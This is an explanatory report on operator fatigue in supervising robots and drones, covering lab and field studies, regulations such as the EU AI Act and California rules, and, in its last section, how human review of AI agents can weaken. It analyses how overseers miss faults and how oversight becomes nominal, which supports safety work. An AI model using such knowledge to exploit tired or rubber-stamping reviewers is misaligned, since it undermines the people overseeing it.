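The workload added by switching control matters most when switches are frequent. With the physical search robot, control changed hands about every 23 seconds when both the person and the software could switch it. If each change raised workload for 30 seconds, the operator's workload would have been elevated almost constantly. People still rated this arrangement as somewhat less work than teleoperation, so the added workload didn't outweigh the benefit of some autonomous driving.

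The time lost to switching also affects when an alarm is worth acting on. In the earlier example, a needless takeover wasted 30 seconds. If the operator then has to take control back, and each change takes 30 seconds, the total is 60. The threshold rises to 60 ÷ (60 + 60), or one half, so an alarm with a 47% chance of being right no longer justifies a takeover. A designer could reduce the lost time by keeping each level of autonomy for several minutes, but the robot would then respond more slowly when the operator needs help.

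### Giving work back to air traffic controllers

Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, adapted automation in the opposite direction, to keep people from disengaging. Fourteen professional controllers supervised simulated air traffic around Munich airport for two 45-minute periods, in random order. In one, the automation stayed at its highest level. In the other, software estimated their vigilance from scalp electrodes and, every five minutes, either kept or changed the level.

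If the controllers' vigilance had mostly been low, they had to accept aircraft and resolve predicted conflicts themselves. The screen also highlighted aircraft they hadn't looked at for a while and displayed questions about the traffic. When vigilance recovered, the automation took back the extra work.

Between the first and last five minutes, the vigilance score fell by 49.9% with fixed automation and by 21.4% with adaptive automation. The software classified 60% of the time as low vigilance with fixed automation, compared with 39% with adaptive automation. Workload on NASA-TLX was slightly higher with adaptive automation (43 compared with 38), but the difference was not significant. One would expect a remedy for passive fatigue to increase workload slightly, and a designer who looked only at workload might have rejected adaptive automation.

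However, the same brain signal both triggered the changes in automation and measured their success. To train the software, the researchers recorded each controller during 15 minutes of quiet monitoring, treating the first five minutes as high vigilance and the last five as low. They also asked two questions about the traffic in the first five minutes and none later, so the software may have learned partly to recognise someone answering questions. Answering questions was also one of the controllers' tasks when the automation dropped to its lower level.

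Eye movements provide some independent support. Controllers looked at new aircraft sooner in the adaptive period (p = 0.045), although the highlighting may have drawn their attention. Ratings of mind-wandering didn't differ significantly. The researchers couldn't measure performance, because controllers had almost nothing to do when the automation was at its highest level. They also didn't ask how tired the controllers were.

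The experiment also does not show that the timing of the changes mattered. Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge that testing this would have required another condition in which the automation changed at random times. If controllers had stayed just as alert in that condition, the benefit would have come from having some manual work, and the electrodes would have been unnecessary.

### Is it worth adapting to the operator?

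The best argument for automatic adaptation is that operators may fail to ask for help when they need it. Someone absorbed in a problem may not think to change the autonomy level, and a supervisor whose attention has drifted may not notice. But the software has to recognise the operator's state correctly, change the level in the right direction and avoid interrupting people who are coping well. None of these experiments shows a system doing all three reliably.

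For an employer choosing a system now, the evidence is stronger for letting operators change the level of autonomy themselves. In the search of the university building, this was faster and less demanding than teleoperation, and letting the software switch as well brought no clear improvement. But none of those operators had been tired beforehand, and a tired operator might switch too late or not at all. Software that suggests a change but leaves the decision to the operator could help while avoiding most conflicts over control.

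During long periods of monitoring, switching to manual control on a fixed schedule might work as well as switching in response to the operator's state. A supervisor could take manual control for ten minutes every hour, which would require no sensors, avoid false alarms and make the changes predictable. Researchers could compare this schedule with an adaptive system that gives the same total amount of manual work, and have operators rate their fatigue throughout a full shift. There would be little reason to use sensors unless the adaptive system left operators less tired or better at catching faults.

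## How tired do robot operators get in the field, and can it be predicted?

Drone pilots at disasters can be measurably impaired after a day or two of work, and pilots at one volcanic eruption hadn't recovered after four days. Most of this evidence comes from one research group and a small number of pilots. Lost sleep, travel and harsh conditions may have tired them as much as flying did, and nobody compared drones with different levels of autonomy. One published model predicts when an operator will be too tired to finish a mission, but its designers have tried it only on an invented one.

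### Drone pilots at three disasters

Ranjana Mehta, Camille Peres and Robin Murphy studied experienced pilots of small drones at Hurricane Harvey in 2017, and at the Kilauea eruption in Hawaii and Hurricane Michael in 2018. To measure fatigue as well as workload, they recorded the pilots' heart rates and tested their reactions with the psychomotor vigilance test.

Texas A&M University announced in July 2019 that the 16 pilots in the study showed elevated fatigue by the third day of each deployment. After only a day at Hurricane Harvey, their impairment was equivalent to a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, above the legal limit of 0.04% for pilots of crewed aircraft.

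Researchers can match a tired person's test result to the alcohol level that causes a similar slowdown. Such a match doesn't show that the pilots flew or made decisions as badly as someone who had been drinking.

Accounts of the study also differ. *Disaster drone pilots are working hard and getting tired research shows* (Williams, 2019) reported that the team observed 23 pilots and that "some pilots" reached the 0.05% level after two days at Harvey. The larger number may include people once for each disaster, since four of the five Kilauea pilots also flew at Michael. *Best Practices to Reduce Fatigue in Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems Pilots* (Peres, Murphy and Mehta, 2023) repeats the claim about one day, but cites a paper about Kilauea for it. The alcohol comparison is best treated as a rough indication that some pilots were seriously impaired early on.

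Drone pilots were less fatigued at Hurricane Michael, where they kept more regular hours, than at the Kilauea eruption. *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies* (Murphy, 2019) describes both 2018 deployments. At Kilauea, five pilots made 44 flights in six days, 16 of them at night. They arrived with jet lag, often wore respirators against volcanic gas, and worked for more than 24 hours on 17 and 18 May. At Michael, 11 pilots made 80 flights in four days. They worked from early morning to sunset, flew only one mission at night, and could take turns if their squad had more than one pilot.

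These figures give about 1.5 flights per pilot per day at Kilauea and 1.8 at Michael. The Michael pilots flew more often but were less tired, so the number of flights alone doesn't explain the pilots' fatigue. Regular hours probably helped, and the larger crews and cleaner air may have helped too.

Murphy links some of the errors at Kilauea to lack of sleep. On the night of 16 May, a squad had to fly a routine mapping mission three times because the drone hadn't recorded images correctly on the first two flights. The next day, a pilot couldn't get the drone to climb and take pictures because someone had left an altitude limit in the settings from an earlier flight in the continental United States. Murphy argues that only the crew's physical condition had changed over those days.

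It is reasonable to suspect fatigue, but a rested pilot could also forget to reset an altitude limit, and Murphy only presumes that human error caused the failed recordings. Pilots' own explanations are also hard to check. CHIRP, a British organisation that collects confidential safety reports, published a report from an American drone pilot who had crossed the country for a mapping job and blamed fatigue for "outright mistakes".

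In the most serious incident at Michael, two squads mapped overlapping areas at the same altitude, and one had to abort its flight to keep the drones from colliding. Murphy points to the crowded airspace and one squad's inexperience, so fatigue may have had little to do with it. The university described all the reported errors at the three disasters as minor.

### Why the Kilauea data are incomplete

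*Field Methods to Quantify Emergency Responder Fatigue* (2020), on the Kilauea deployment, gives the clearest published account of how the team measured fatigue. Mehta and three colleagues used a three-minute version of the reaction test and a wrist heart-rate sensor on the pilots. Over four days, the pilots' reactions and heart measurements didn't return to baseline.

Some pilots stopped taking the test because it was hard to fit in around their missions. There were at most five pilots, so each one who dropped out could change the average considerably. For example, if five pilots' reactions slowed by 20, 30, 40, 80 and 100 milliseconds, the average would be 54. If the two slowest then stopped taking the test, the average would fall to 30, and the group would seem to be recovering although nobody had improved. Nobody knows how tired the missing pilots at Kilauea were, but if the busiest pilots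 were both the most tired and the least able to stop for a test, the results would understate the group's fatigue.

All of the pilots also declined to rate their workload, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the fatigue came from demanding flights and how much from too little sleep. They couldn't use the heart measurements to settle this, because heat, stress and carrying equipment can all raise heart rate.

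A reliable baseline is also hard to get. *Water, lava, and wind*, the team's 2023 paper about research at the three disasters, notes that pilots often arrive already tired from a long drive. If they take the first test in that state, later results will look closer to normal than they are. Testing pilots at home, a week or more before anyone is called out, would give a better baseline.

These gaps are hard to avoid during a rescue. In *Participant Observer Ethnography in Disaster Robotics*, Murphy argues that working alongside the crew and taking notes may be the only practical and ethical way to study them. An observer can record when someone slept and what went wrong, but can't deprive half of the pilots of sleep to measure the effect.

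Exercises give researchers more control. Peres and colleagues report that skill-based errors in handling drone data became more frequent as one overnight exercise went on. They show the errors by time, not by how tired each person was. The time of night, the length of the shift and perhaps people's jobs also changed, so fatigue isn't the only possible cause. The group's later paper, *Human-Robot Team Vulnerabilities under Fatigue during sUAS Disaster Response Simulations* (2024), studies the effects of fatigue on people and drones in simulated disaster responses.

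### Errors at Hurricane Ian

Murphy, Manzini and Peres (2024), in *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, examined the logs of 34 drone missions after Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022. They found 51 human errors, and only three missions had none. Four missions failed to produce the images or maps that commanders needed. Most of the other errors, such as a squad mislabelling its files, delayed the data or reduced its quality.

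The researchers didn't measure fatigue or workload. Most squad members were visibly tired when they returned, but pilots objected to being asked questions, even while waiting for their data to copy. The paper suggests fatigue as a possible explanation for the pattern of errors but doesn't link any particular error to it.

The table divides the errors into procedural ones, such as delivering files in the wrong format, and skill-based ones, such as setting up the drone incorrectly. The rates are calculated from the daily counts.

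| | 29 September | 30 September | 1 October | 2 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions | 6 | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| Errors | 10 | 5 | 20 | 16 |
| Procedural errors per mission | 0.83 | 0.20 | 1.14 | 1.44 |
| Skill-based errors per mission | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Errors by law enforcement squads | 0 | 0 | 16 | 6 |

Procedural errors became more common after the second day. Murphy and colleagues reason that squads should have improved as they got used to the procedures, so fatigue might explain why they seemed to get worse.

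However, the squads also changed. Law enforcement squads made 16 of the 20 errors on the third day, which was their first day of flying at this disaster. They can't have flown on the first two days, because every mission on those days had at least one error and none of those errors were theirs. They may have arrived tired, but days of flying at this disaster can't explain the jump in errors. A better test would be to follow each squad from its first mission to its last.

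Skill-based errors became less common at Ian but more common during the overnight exercise. The type of mission and the people involved seem likely to have had a large effect on these errors, because fatigue could explain both changes only if it affected squads differently in different settings. At Ian, ten of the 16 skill-based errors were failures to set the drone to record an extra file on manual flights, and squads flew fewer manual missions later on.

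Autonomous flight didn't clearly reduce the number of errors. Missions with autonomous flights averaged 1.3 errors (26 in total), and those with manual flights averaged about 1.5 (25 in total). Three missions used both kinds of flight and count towards both figures. Commanders chose the type of flight to suit the job, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of autonomy.

Most of the recorded errors happened when the drone wasn't flying. Squads made 13 while preparing, three during the flight and 35 afterwards, when they checked, labelled and delivered the data. The logs probably omit many in-flight errors, because the data managers mainly noticed errors that affected the data. Even so, a more autonomous drone wouldn't have prevented a tired pilot from mislabelling files. Murphy and colleagues suggest that software to help with setup and remind squads of each mission's requirements might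 be more useful than further flight autonomy.

Three errors during autonomous missions were especially serious because each lost the team a day. The drones followed the correct routes and took pictures at the right intervals, but a software bug had tilted their cameras to the wrong angle. The pilots could have seen this on their screens and flown again with other software, but they didn't. Murphy and colleagues suggest that the pilots had lost track of what the drone was doing, or assumed that the camera was working because the navigation was. Fatigue could also have made them less attentive, but the logs aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

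Peres and colleagues recommend checking the data after every flight, which could catch a tilted camera before the squad leaves the site. They also advise pilots to take turns flying and commanders to keep a fresh squad in reserve for night work. This advice comes from the team's research and experience, not controlled trials. The checks also have to work when people are tired. One squad at Ian forgot to turn on recording, then overlooked the missing data when it inspected the results.

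### Sleep and errors in a Navy exercise

*Effects of Fatigue on Operational Performance in Navy Expeditionary Robotics Operators* (2024) found no simple link between lost sleep and errors among US Navy robotics operators. The study followed four platoons (39 people) through a five-day field exercise with small boats and various robots. Wristbands tracked the operators' sleep and produced an alertness score, and instructors recorded their errors.

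| | Platoon 1 | Platoon 2 | Platoon 3 | Platoon 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Alertness | Fell | More stable | More stable | Fell |
| Sleep quality | Lower | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Errors | 9 | 5 | 10 | 2 |

The two platoons that slept worse made 11 errors in total, compared with 15 for the two that slept better. Instructors also considered the two tired platoons the most competent. The researchers suggest that these platoons found ways to compensate for their fatigue. They may also have been capable, highly motivated platoons that slept less because they worked harder. Members of the tired platoons did report feeling more pressure.

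The error counts are a poor measure of how serious the errors were. Platoon 2 made only five, but instructors ended its exercise a day early because too many were critical. The researchers also write that platoons 1 and 4 made more errors than the others or a similar number, which doesn't fit the two errors they report for platoon 4.

The alertness scores are estimates based on sleep, not ratings of how tired people felt or tests of their reactions. The study didn't compare robots with different levels of autonomy, and four platoons are too few to separate fatigue from skill. Still, the study shows why an employer can't assume the crew with the least sleep will make the most mistakes.

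### A model that combines sleep and task difficulty

*Predicting Human-Robot Team Performance Based on Cognitive Fatigue* (Wan and Zhou, 2023) proposes a way to estimate before a mission whether an operator can finish it. Wan and Zhou wanted to avoid relying on sensors, which can be impractical in the field. Their model combines SAFTE, an existing model of how sleep affects performance, with Fitts' law, which predicts how long a movement takes.

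*Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) had used SAFTE for human-robot teams ten years earlier. SAFTE treats rest as a reserve that drains while a person is awake. It adjusts for the body clock and for grogginess after waking. In Wan and Zhou's version, an operator's effectiveness before a mission is

effectiveness = sleep reserve + body clock − grogginess.

The reserve is measured as a share of its maximum. In their example, a fully rested operator starts work two hours after waking. The reserve is 1, the body clock adds 0.035 and grogginess subtracts 0.05, so starting effectiveness is 0.985, or 98.5%.

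The same formula gives a much lower figure after a night like those at Kilauea. The full reserve is 2,880 units, and it drains by 30 units an hour after the first two hours awake. After 24 hours awake, 2,220 units remain, or 77%. A body clock at its lowest point subtracts another 8 points, so the operator would begin a mission at about 69%.

Fitts' law supplies the time that the task should take:

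time = a + b × difficulty.

In the original version, difficulty goes up by one unit each time the distance to a target doubles or the target's width halves. Wan and Zhou extend this to three dimensions by adding up the difficulty of moving, turning and choosing a direction at each step of the robot's task. b is the number of extra seconds an operator needs for each unit of difficulty, so a lower b means more skill. The constant a is a fixed amount of time, which they leave out when calculating an operator's progress.

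The hypothetical mission has a difficulty of 1,500. The skill values, 7.9 for experienced users and 17.0 for less experienced ones, come from an earlier study by the same researchers in which people teleoperated a wheeled robot with an arm. Without fatigue, the experienced operator would need 7.9 × 1,500 = 11,850 seconds, or about 3.3 hours, and the less experienced one would need 17.0 × 1,500 = 25,500 seconds, or about 7.1 hours.

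The model then adds fatigue from the task. An operator starts with 75 units of attention, which drain faster when the task is more demanding or the operator is short of sleep. Demand depends on how much of the task is left:

demand = arctan(remaining difficulty ÷ 3,600) ÷ (π ÷ 6).

At the start of the whole mission, demand is about 0.75. If the operator sees only the first third of the mission, with a difficulty of 500, demand is about 0.26. The model therefore predicts that splitting a mission makes it less tiring, even though the total work stays the same.

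As the operator's attention drains, their effectiveness drops and they work more slowly. At 50% effectiveness, each step takes twice as long. The mission ends early if effectiveness reaches zero, although Wan and Zhou say a real organisation should set a higher limit for safety.

### Predictions for the same mission

The table shows their predictions for an unbroken mission and for one in three equal parts with five-minute rests between them.

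| | Experienced operator | Less experienced operator |
|---|---|---|
| No fatigue | Finishes in 3.3 hours | Finishes in 7.1 hours |
| Unbroken mission | Stops at 2.49 hours | Stops at 2.32 hours |
| Three parts with rests | Finishes in 3.86 hours, at 76.91% effectiveness | Stops at 6.45 hours |

Wan and Zhou also describe a split mission without rests, but they repeat the description and results of the version with rests. They therefore give no separate figures for splitting alone, although they conclude that splitting makes the mission possible and that rests improve performance further.

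A more serious problem with the printed equations is that their results depend on how often the calculation is repeated. At each step, the model subtracts the full gap between attention and its maximum from effectiveness, however short the step is. If attention stays 1% below its maximum for an hour, effectiveness falls by 60 percentage points when the calculation runs every minute, but by only six when it runs every ten minutes.

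Wan and Zhou don't state the interval they used, but a 100-second interval closely reproduces their results for both operators on the unbroken mission. With that interval, the experienced operator's attention has fallen by only about 2% when their effectiveness reaches zero. With a ten-minute interval, the same operator finishes the unbroken mission in just under four hours, with about two thirds of their effectiveness left. The prediction that a rested, experienced person can't finish the mission therefore depends on the interval chosen for the computation, which has nothing to do with fatigue.

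The 100-second interval also reproduces the experienced operator's result with rests, so the repeated figures do seem to belong to that version. Without rests, the split mission would take this operator about 4.9 hours and leave them with less than a tenth of their effectiveness. Two five-minute breaks would save about an hour because each one restores the operator's attention completely. Crews might well benefit from breaks, but the size of this effect is not a reliable basis for planning shifts.

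### What it would take to validate the model

Wan and Zhou took the skill values from real people, but the mission was hypothetical, and no one measured fatigue to compare with the predictions. Many of the other numbers come from research on transport and machinery. Wan and Zhou say that future work should measure them in robot operators.

Researchers have begun to collect some of the data for the part based on Fitts' law. In *Using Fitts' Law to Benchmark Assisted Human-Robot Performance*, Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024) varied the difficulty of a reaching task and the robot's autonomy with 24 people, and found that both could be used to model performance. They measured cognitive load and trust, not fatigue. Wan and Zhou's model has no separate term for autonomy, so a designer would have to represent assistance as an easier task or a more skilled operator. Results like these could show whether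 either substitution works.

Measuring operator fatigue requires data from people who operate the same robot for several hours. Researchers would first measure each person's skill in short trials while rested and track their sleep for several nights. Each person would then do the mission without interruption, in parts, and in parts with rests between them, on different days and in random order. At regular intervals, the researchers would record progress and errors, ask how tired the person was, and give a short reaction test. Some sessions would have to run without the tests to keep them from acting as extra breaks.

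With the 100-second interval, the model predicts that the experienced operator on the unbroken mission will work at only about a third of normal speed after two hours, which would be easy to check. If a group of rested, experienced people slowed by only 10%, the model would be badly wrong for this kind of work. The researchers should fix the interval and all the other values before the trial, since they could otherwise adjust them until the predictions matched the results.

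Even a model that passed this test would cover only active fatigue. In the model, attention drains more slowly when a task is less demanding, so it would predict that a supervisor with almost nothing to do stays effective for a very long time. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* describes a separate model in which boredom reduces performance over time, and supervisory control would need something similar. Testing it would require some participants to supervise an autonomous robot for as long as others steered one by hand.

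Researchers would also need field data, because a laboratory mission leaves out the heat, travel and interrupted sleep of a disaster. Pilots could wear a sleep tracker and take a three-minute test before and after each shift, if commanders set aside time for it. The researchers could then check whether the model predicts a pilot's errors better than hours awake do. If it doesn't, commanders could use hours awake alone to decide who needs rest.

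## What do the findings mean for human oversight of autonomous systems?

Employers should plan for overseers to notice less as a quiet watch goes on. The rules described below mostly require that a trained person be able to step in. Only one set limits working hours, and only for a minority of overseers. None requires testing whether people still catch faults at the end of a shift. People who oversee AI software agents probably face similar problems, but that is an inference from work with robots and other automation.

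### Three steps that all have to work

To keep a fault from causing harm, an overseer has to notice it, judge it correctly and act in time. Suppose, for illustration, that an overseer notices 90% of faults, judges 90% of those correctly and acts in time on 90% of the ones judged correctly. The overseer then stops only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of faults. If a long watch reduces the share of faults noticed to 70% and doesn't affect the other steps, the total drops to 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 57%.

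The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so a fault that is hard to notice is no harder than any other to judge or act on, which may not be true. If the overseer failed on the same tenth of faults at every step, they would stop 90% of faults, not 73%. Fatigue could also weaken all three steps at once. If it reduced noticing to 70% and the other two steps to 80%, the overseer would stop 45% of faults. An employer therefore can't have much confidence in a figure obtained by testing each step separately and multiplying the results. It is safer to measure the whole chain, from the moment the fault appears to the correct response.

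The arithmetic also helps in deciding what to improve. Better training in diagnosis achieves little if people have stopped looking at the screen. Starting from 57%, perfect judgement would raise the total to 63%, while getting noticing back to 90% would raise it to 73%.

### Staffing, watches and alerts

Employers should base staffing on how fast people work late in a shift and leave some spare capacity, though this recommendation is an inference rather than a measured result.

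Averages are a poor guide to staffing because robots can all need help at once for the same reason. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more when a blackout put out traffic signals in San Francisco in December 2025. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The paper doesn't report how many people Waymo had on duty or how tired they were.

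Suppose each of 100 cars needs one minute of help every two hours. That makes 50 minutes of work an hour, which one person can just about manage if the requests are evenly spread. If all 100 cars stop together, the last one waits more than an hour and a half. Five people would still need 20 minutes to clear the queue. A company could reduce the wait with reserve staff or with cars that need less help. Waymo has since updated its software to handle blackouts better.

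The experiments measured performance during a watch but did not establish a maximum length for one. The declines among the soldiers and the students with drones began within the first hour, which suggests that people should change over or switch tasks sooner than that if a fault needs a quick response. None of the experiments tested a particular rotation. Changing over also takes time, since the new person has to find out what each robot is doing. If that takes three minutes, a change every half hour takes 10% of the overseer's time, compared with 2.5% for a change every two hours.

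The chime that researchers tested on MIT students had no significant benefit. A robot that asks for help seems more promising, but these experiments didn't test one, and it could ask only about faults it detects.

Suppose the robot flags 60% of its faults and the tired overseer always notices a flagged one. If they still notice 70% of the rest, they notice 88% overall and stop 71% of faults. But they might come to depend on the alerts and notice only 30% of the unflagged faults. They would then notice 72% overall and stop 58%, almost the same share as without alerts. Tests of an alert should therefore include faults that don't trigger it.

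### Training and late-shift tests

The satellite and polishing experiments suggest that operators should learn a new system when they are rested. Trainees also need practice with faults that rarely occur at work. The overconfident novices in the tunnel experiment never saw how their interventions turned out. Showing trainees the result of each intervention might make their confidence more accurate, but this is untested.

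An employer could plant faults to check whether people still catch them in the seventh hour. The robot studies have not tested this as a workplace measure, and it would take many planted faults. If an overseer catches 14 of 20 late in their shifts, the estimated rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. If a whole team catches 140 of 200, the range narrows to between 63% and 76%. Planted faults could therefore provide enough data to judge a shift pattern, but usually not to judge one person.

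Planted faults give people more to do, so frequent ones may keep the overseer alert and make a dull watch look safer than it is. They should be about as rare as real faults, which means collecting results over weeks. The tests should also record how sure people are of their answers, since a steady detection rate can hide the loss of reliable confidence seen in the sonar analysts.

### What the EU requires

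The EU AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. These systems include software for ranking job applicants and AI in some regulated products. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a safe stop. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

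The requirements cover all three steps in the chain, but mostly by specifying what the system must make possible. Article 14 sets no limit on hours and no test for overseers, though general labour law may still restrict shifts. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds duties for organisations that use the systems. These organisations must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but can organise their own resources as they choose. An organisation could appear to comply by assigning one capable person to watch far too many systems, although it would struggle to argue that the person had the necessary support.

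Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. That risk is real, but the students who supervised drones accepted fewer recommendations as time went on. Warning such people against over-reliance could make them ignore even more good advice. A duty to keep overseers' reliance in line with how often the system is right would cover both too much reliance and too little.

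The rule closest to a staffing ratio covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by their face. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum work. If each person catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 84%, because both miss only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If both are at the end of the same night shift and tend to miss the same false matches, the second check adds much less.

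### Drones and driverless cars in the United States

Part 107, the US Federal Aviation Administration's current rule for small commercial drones, allows one person to fly only one drone at a time unless the agency grants a waiver. It sets no limit on flying hours, but people must not fly if they know that a physical or mental condition would make it unsafe. Pilots must pass a test on the rules, but it does not measure whether they can stay alert.

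The FAA has proposed a new rule, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* describes a "flight coordinator" who could monitor several drones at once, and DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) reports that operating companies would have to make sure their staff were qualified and fit for duty. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* gives 7 December 2026 as the deadline for the final rule. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that a transport department official said in July that the final rule would closely follow what was already public. If it does, companies will take on more of the responsibility for how many drones one person can safely watch, which makes evidence on fatigue and fan-out more important.

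California has gone further on fatigue, but only for some remote workers. Its new rules, adopted in April 2026, distinguish remote drivers, who steer or brake a vehicle from a distance, from remote assistants, who advise a vehicle that continues to drive itself. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies that test driverless vehicles to describe how they assess remote drivers' fatigue and how they will reduce or prevent it. The section on remote assistants has no such requirement. Companies can choose how many assistants to have available, but must describe how they decide.

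| | Limit on hours | Number of systems per person | Evidence that oversight works |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | None | None (two people must check a biometric match, with exceptions) | Design must allow effective oversight, with no set test |
| US drones, Part 107 | None | One drone, unless waived | Knowledge test for pilots |
| California, remote drivers | Heavy vehicles only | None | Training, assessment and a fatigue plan |
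| California, remote assistants | None | None (company explains its staffing) | Training and assessment |

According to the California State Assembly, remote drivers of heavy vehicles may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour working period, while remote drivers of lighter vehicles have no limit. But California's taxi and ride-hailing drivers must take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving in a day. Eleven hours is nearly three times the length of the longest supervision session in the experiments, so the results can't show whether that limit is safe.

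One California requirement sets a measurable standard. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, with staff who know what the vehicle is doing. The requirement covers only problems that someone outside the company has already noticed, but a regulator could write a similar standard for how quickly remote staff respond to a vehicle's own request for help.

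### What an inquiry into remote assistants found

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies about their remote assistants. All seven refused to disclose how often assistants step in, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that number, nobody outside the companies can calculate how many vehicles one assistant could reasonably handle, or tell whether the job is mostly waiting or mostly rushing.

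The companies did provide some figures for latency, the delay between vehicle and assistant. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its US assistants and 250 for those overseas, who make up half of its remote assistants. The report treats this difference as a safety concern. There is no federal standard for acceptable delay.

Waning human attention can add a longer delay than the network does. The soldiers' average response slowed by 0.24 seconds over the first 45 minutes of their watches, more than twice the extra 0.1 seconds on Waymo's overseas connection. Yet the report doesn't cover shift length, fatigue or the number of vehicles per assistant. Senator Edward J. Markey's planned bill would set standards for assistants' location, qualifications and latency, and require companies to report on their operations, according to his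 office. Shift data would be an obvious addition to the companies' reports.

The inquiry also describes a failure that faster connections might not have prevented. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a human assistant, although the companies all said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The assistant was paying attention to the car, so the chain seems to have failed at judgement. The report doesn't suggest that fatigue was involved, but it shows that a human check can introduce an error as well as remove one. The simple three-step calculation leaves out this possibility.

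### From robots to AI agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, such as changing a company's software or handling customers' refunds. A person may have to approve each step, or may only watch and stop the agent if something looks wrong. The drone-labelling experiment compared similar arrangements, and people left more of the drones' mistakes uncorrected when the drones could go ahead without approval. But none of the experiments in the earlier sections used AI agents, so applying their findings to agents is an inference.

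We can expect some of these findings to carry over to the oversight of software agents. People in several of the experiments worked only at a screen, accepting or rejecting a computer's answer about a tank, a photograph or a shape on the seabed, which is close to what someone who reviews an agent does. The fatigue comes from hours of judging and waiting, which are much the same whether the computer controls a drone or a customer database.

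One important difference is speed, because a robot has to travel before it can make its next mistake, while an agent can take its next step almost at once. If five agents each ask for approval 60 times an hour, the reviewer gets 300 requests an hour, or one every 12 seconds. When a proper check takes 30 seconds, even a fully alert reviewer can keep up with only two of the five agents. On a busy day, this workload seems likely to cause active fatigue, and the obvious remedy is to send the reviewer fewer requests.

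A software agent's mistakes can also be harder to see than a robot's. It is easy to notice a robot stuck against a wall, but a wrong line in a program may look correct. The nearest example from the robot experiments is the tunnel robot that drove smoothly into a passage it had already explored. But software can keep a complete record of an agent's steps for a second reviewer to check later without rushing, while robot supervisors often have only a camera view and a map.

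A reviewer's missed error is more serious when no one can undo it. A company can restore an edited file from a backup within minutes, but it can't recall a payment or a leaked document so easily. Robot errors also range from a wrong turn that causes a delay to a fall down a shaft in which the team loses the robot. Stopping a ground robot is usually safe, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished. A stop button for an agent therefore needs a way to reverse or complete the unfinished work.

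Fatigue might affect reviewers of agents differently than it affected the drone supervisors. The students supervising the drones could ignore the computer's recommendation and quickly choose their own answer about a tank. Someone reviewing 200 lines of an agent's code might need an hour to work out an independent answer. Approving is the easiest option and lets the work continue, so tired reviewers may approve too much. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers the same mix of good and bad requests early and late in the day.

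The useful measure of oversight is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer stops, and finding it requires some requests that the employer knows to be harmful. The approval rate alone isn't enough. If an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, a careful reviewer might reject 18 of the harmful ones and 10 harmless ones by mistake, for an approval rate of 97.2%. A reviewer who rejected 28 requests at random would have the same approval rate but would stop fewer than one harmful request on average. A rising approval rate doesn't prove fatigue either, because the agent may have improved.

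### Designing for tired people

People who think oversight can withstand fatigue can argue for systems in which a lapse in attention does little damage, so that nobody has to concentrate for eight hours. The MIT mission moved slowly enough to allow for such lapses. A company can allow for them with an AI agent by delaying outgoing payments for an hour, having the agent work on a copy of the data, or making it wait when nobody answers.

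It can also reserve its reviewers for the decisions that matter. If only five of the 300 hourly requests in the earlier example are hard to undo, software checks could handle the other 295 and leave the reviewer up to 12 minutes for each of the five. Those five would arrive as questions, so the reviewer wouldn't have to search a quiet screen for them. But if the software marked a harmful request as routine, no person would see it, so somebody should also check a random sample of the routine requests.

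The opposing argument is that oversight will become nominal, with a named person in the role who stops almost nothing. One reason is that a second reviewer, a shorter watch and a reserve for emergencies all cost money every day, while the accidents they prevent go unseen. Another is that companies can treat appointing someone as sufficient. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams often point to an organisational chart when they need to document human oversight.

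More reliable automation also makes oversight harder. At 300 actions an hour, an agent takes 2,400 actions in an eight-hour shift. If 1% are harmful, that is 24 a shift, which gives the overseer plenty of practice at spotting them. If only 0.01% are harmful, the overseer sees one about every four shifts, after nearly 10,000 harmless actions. Boredom and reasonable expectation would both lead the overseer to assume that the next action is harmless.

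But a very good agent with nominal oversight may still be safer than a poor agent with excellent oversight. If the poor agent attempts 24 harmful actions per shift and the reviewer stops 73% of them, between six and seven get through. The better agent, with no effective reviewer, averages about one harmful action every four shifts. The comparison changes if the rare remaining faults are much more serious, or if an attacker causes them deliberately. The company would also be wrong to count a nominal reviewer as a safeguard when deciding how much freedom to give the agent.

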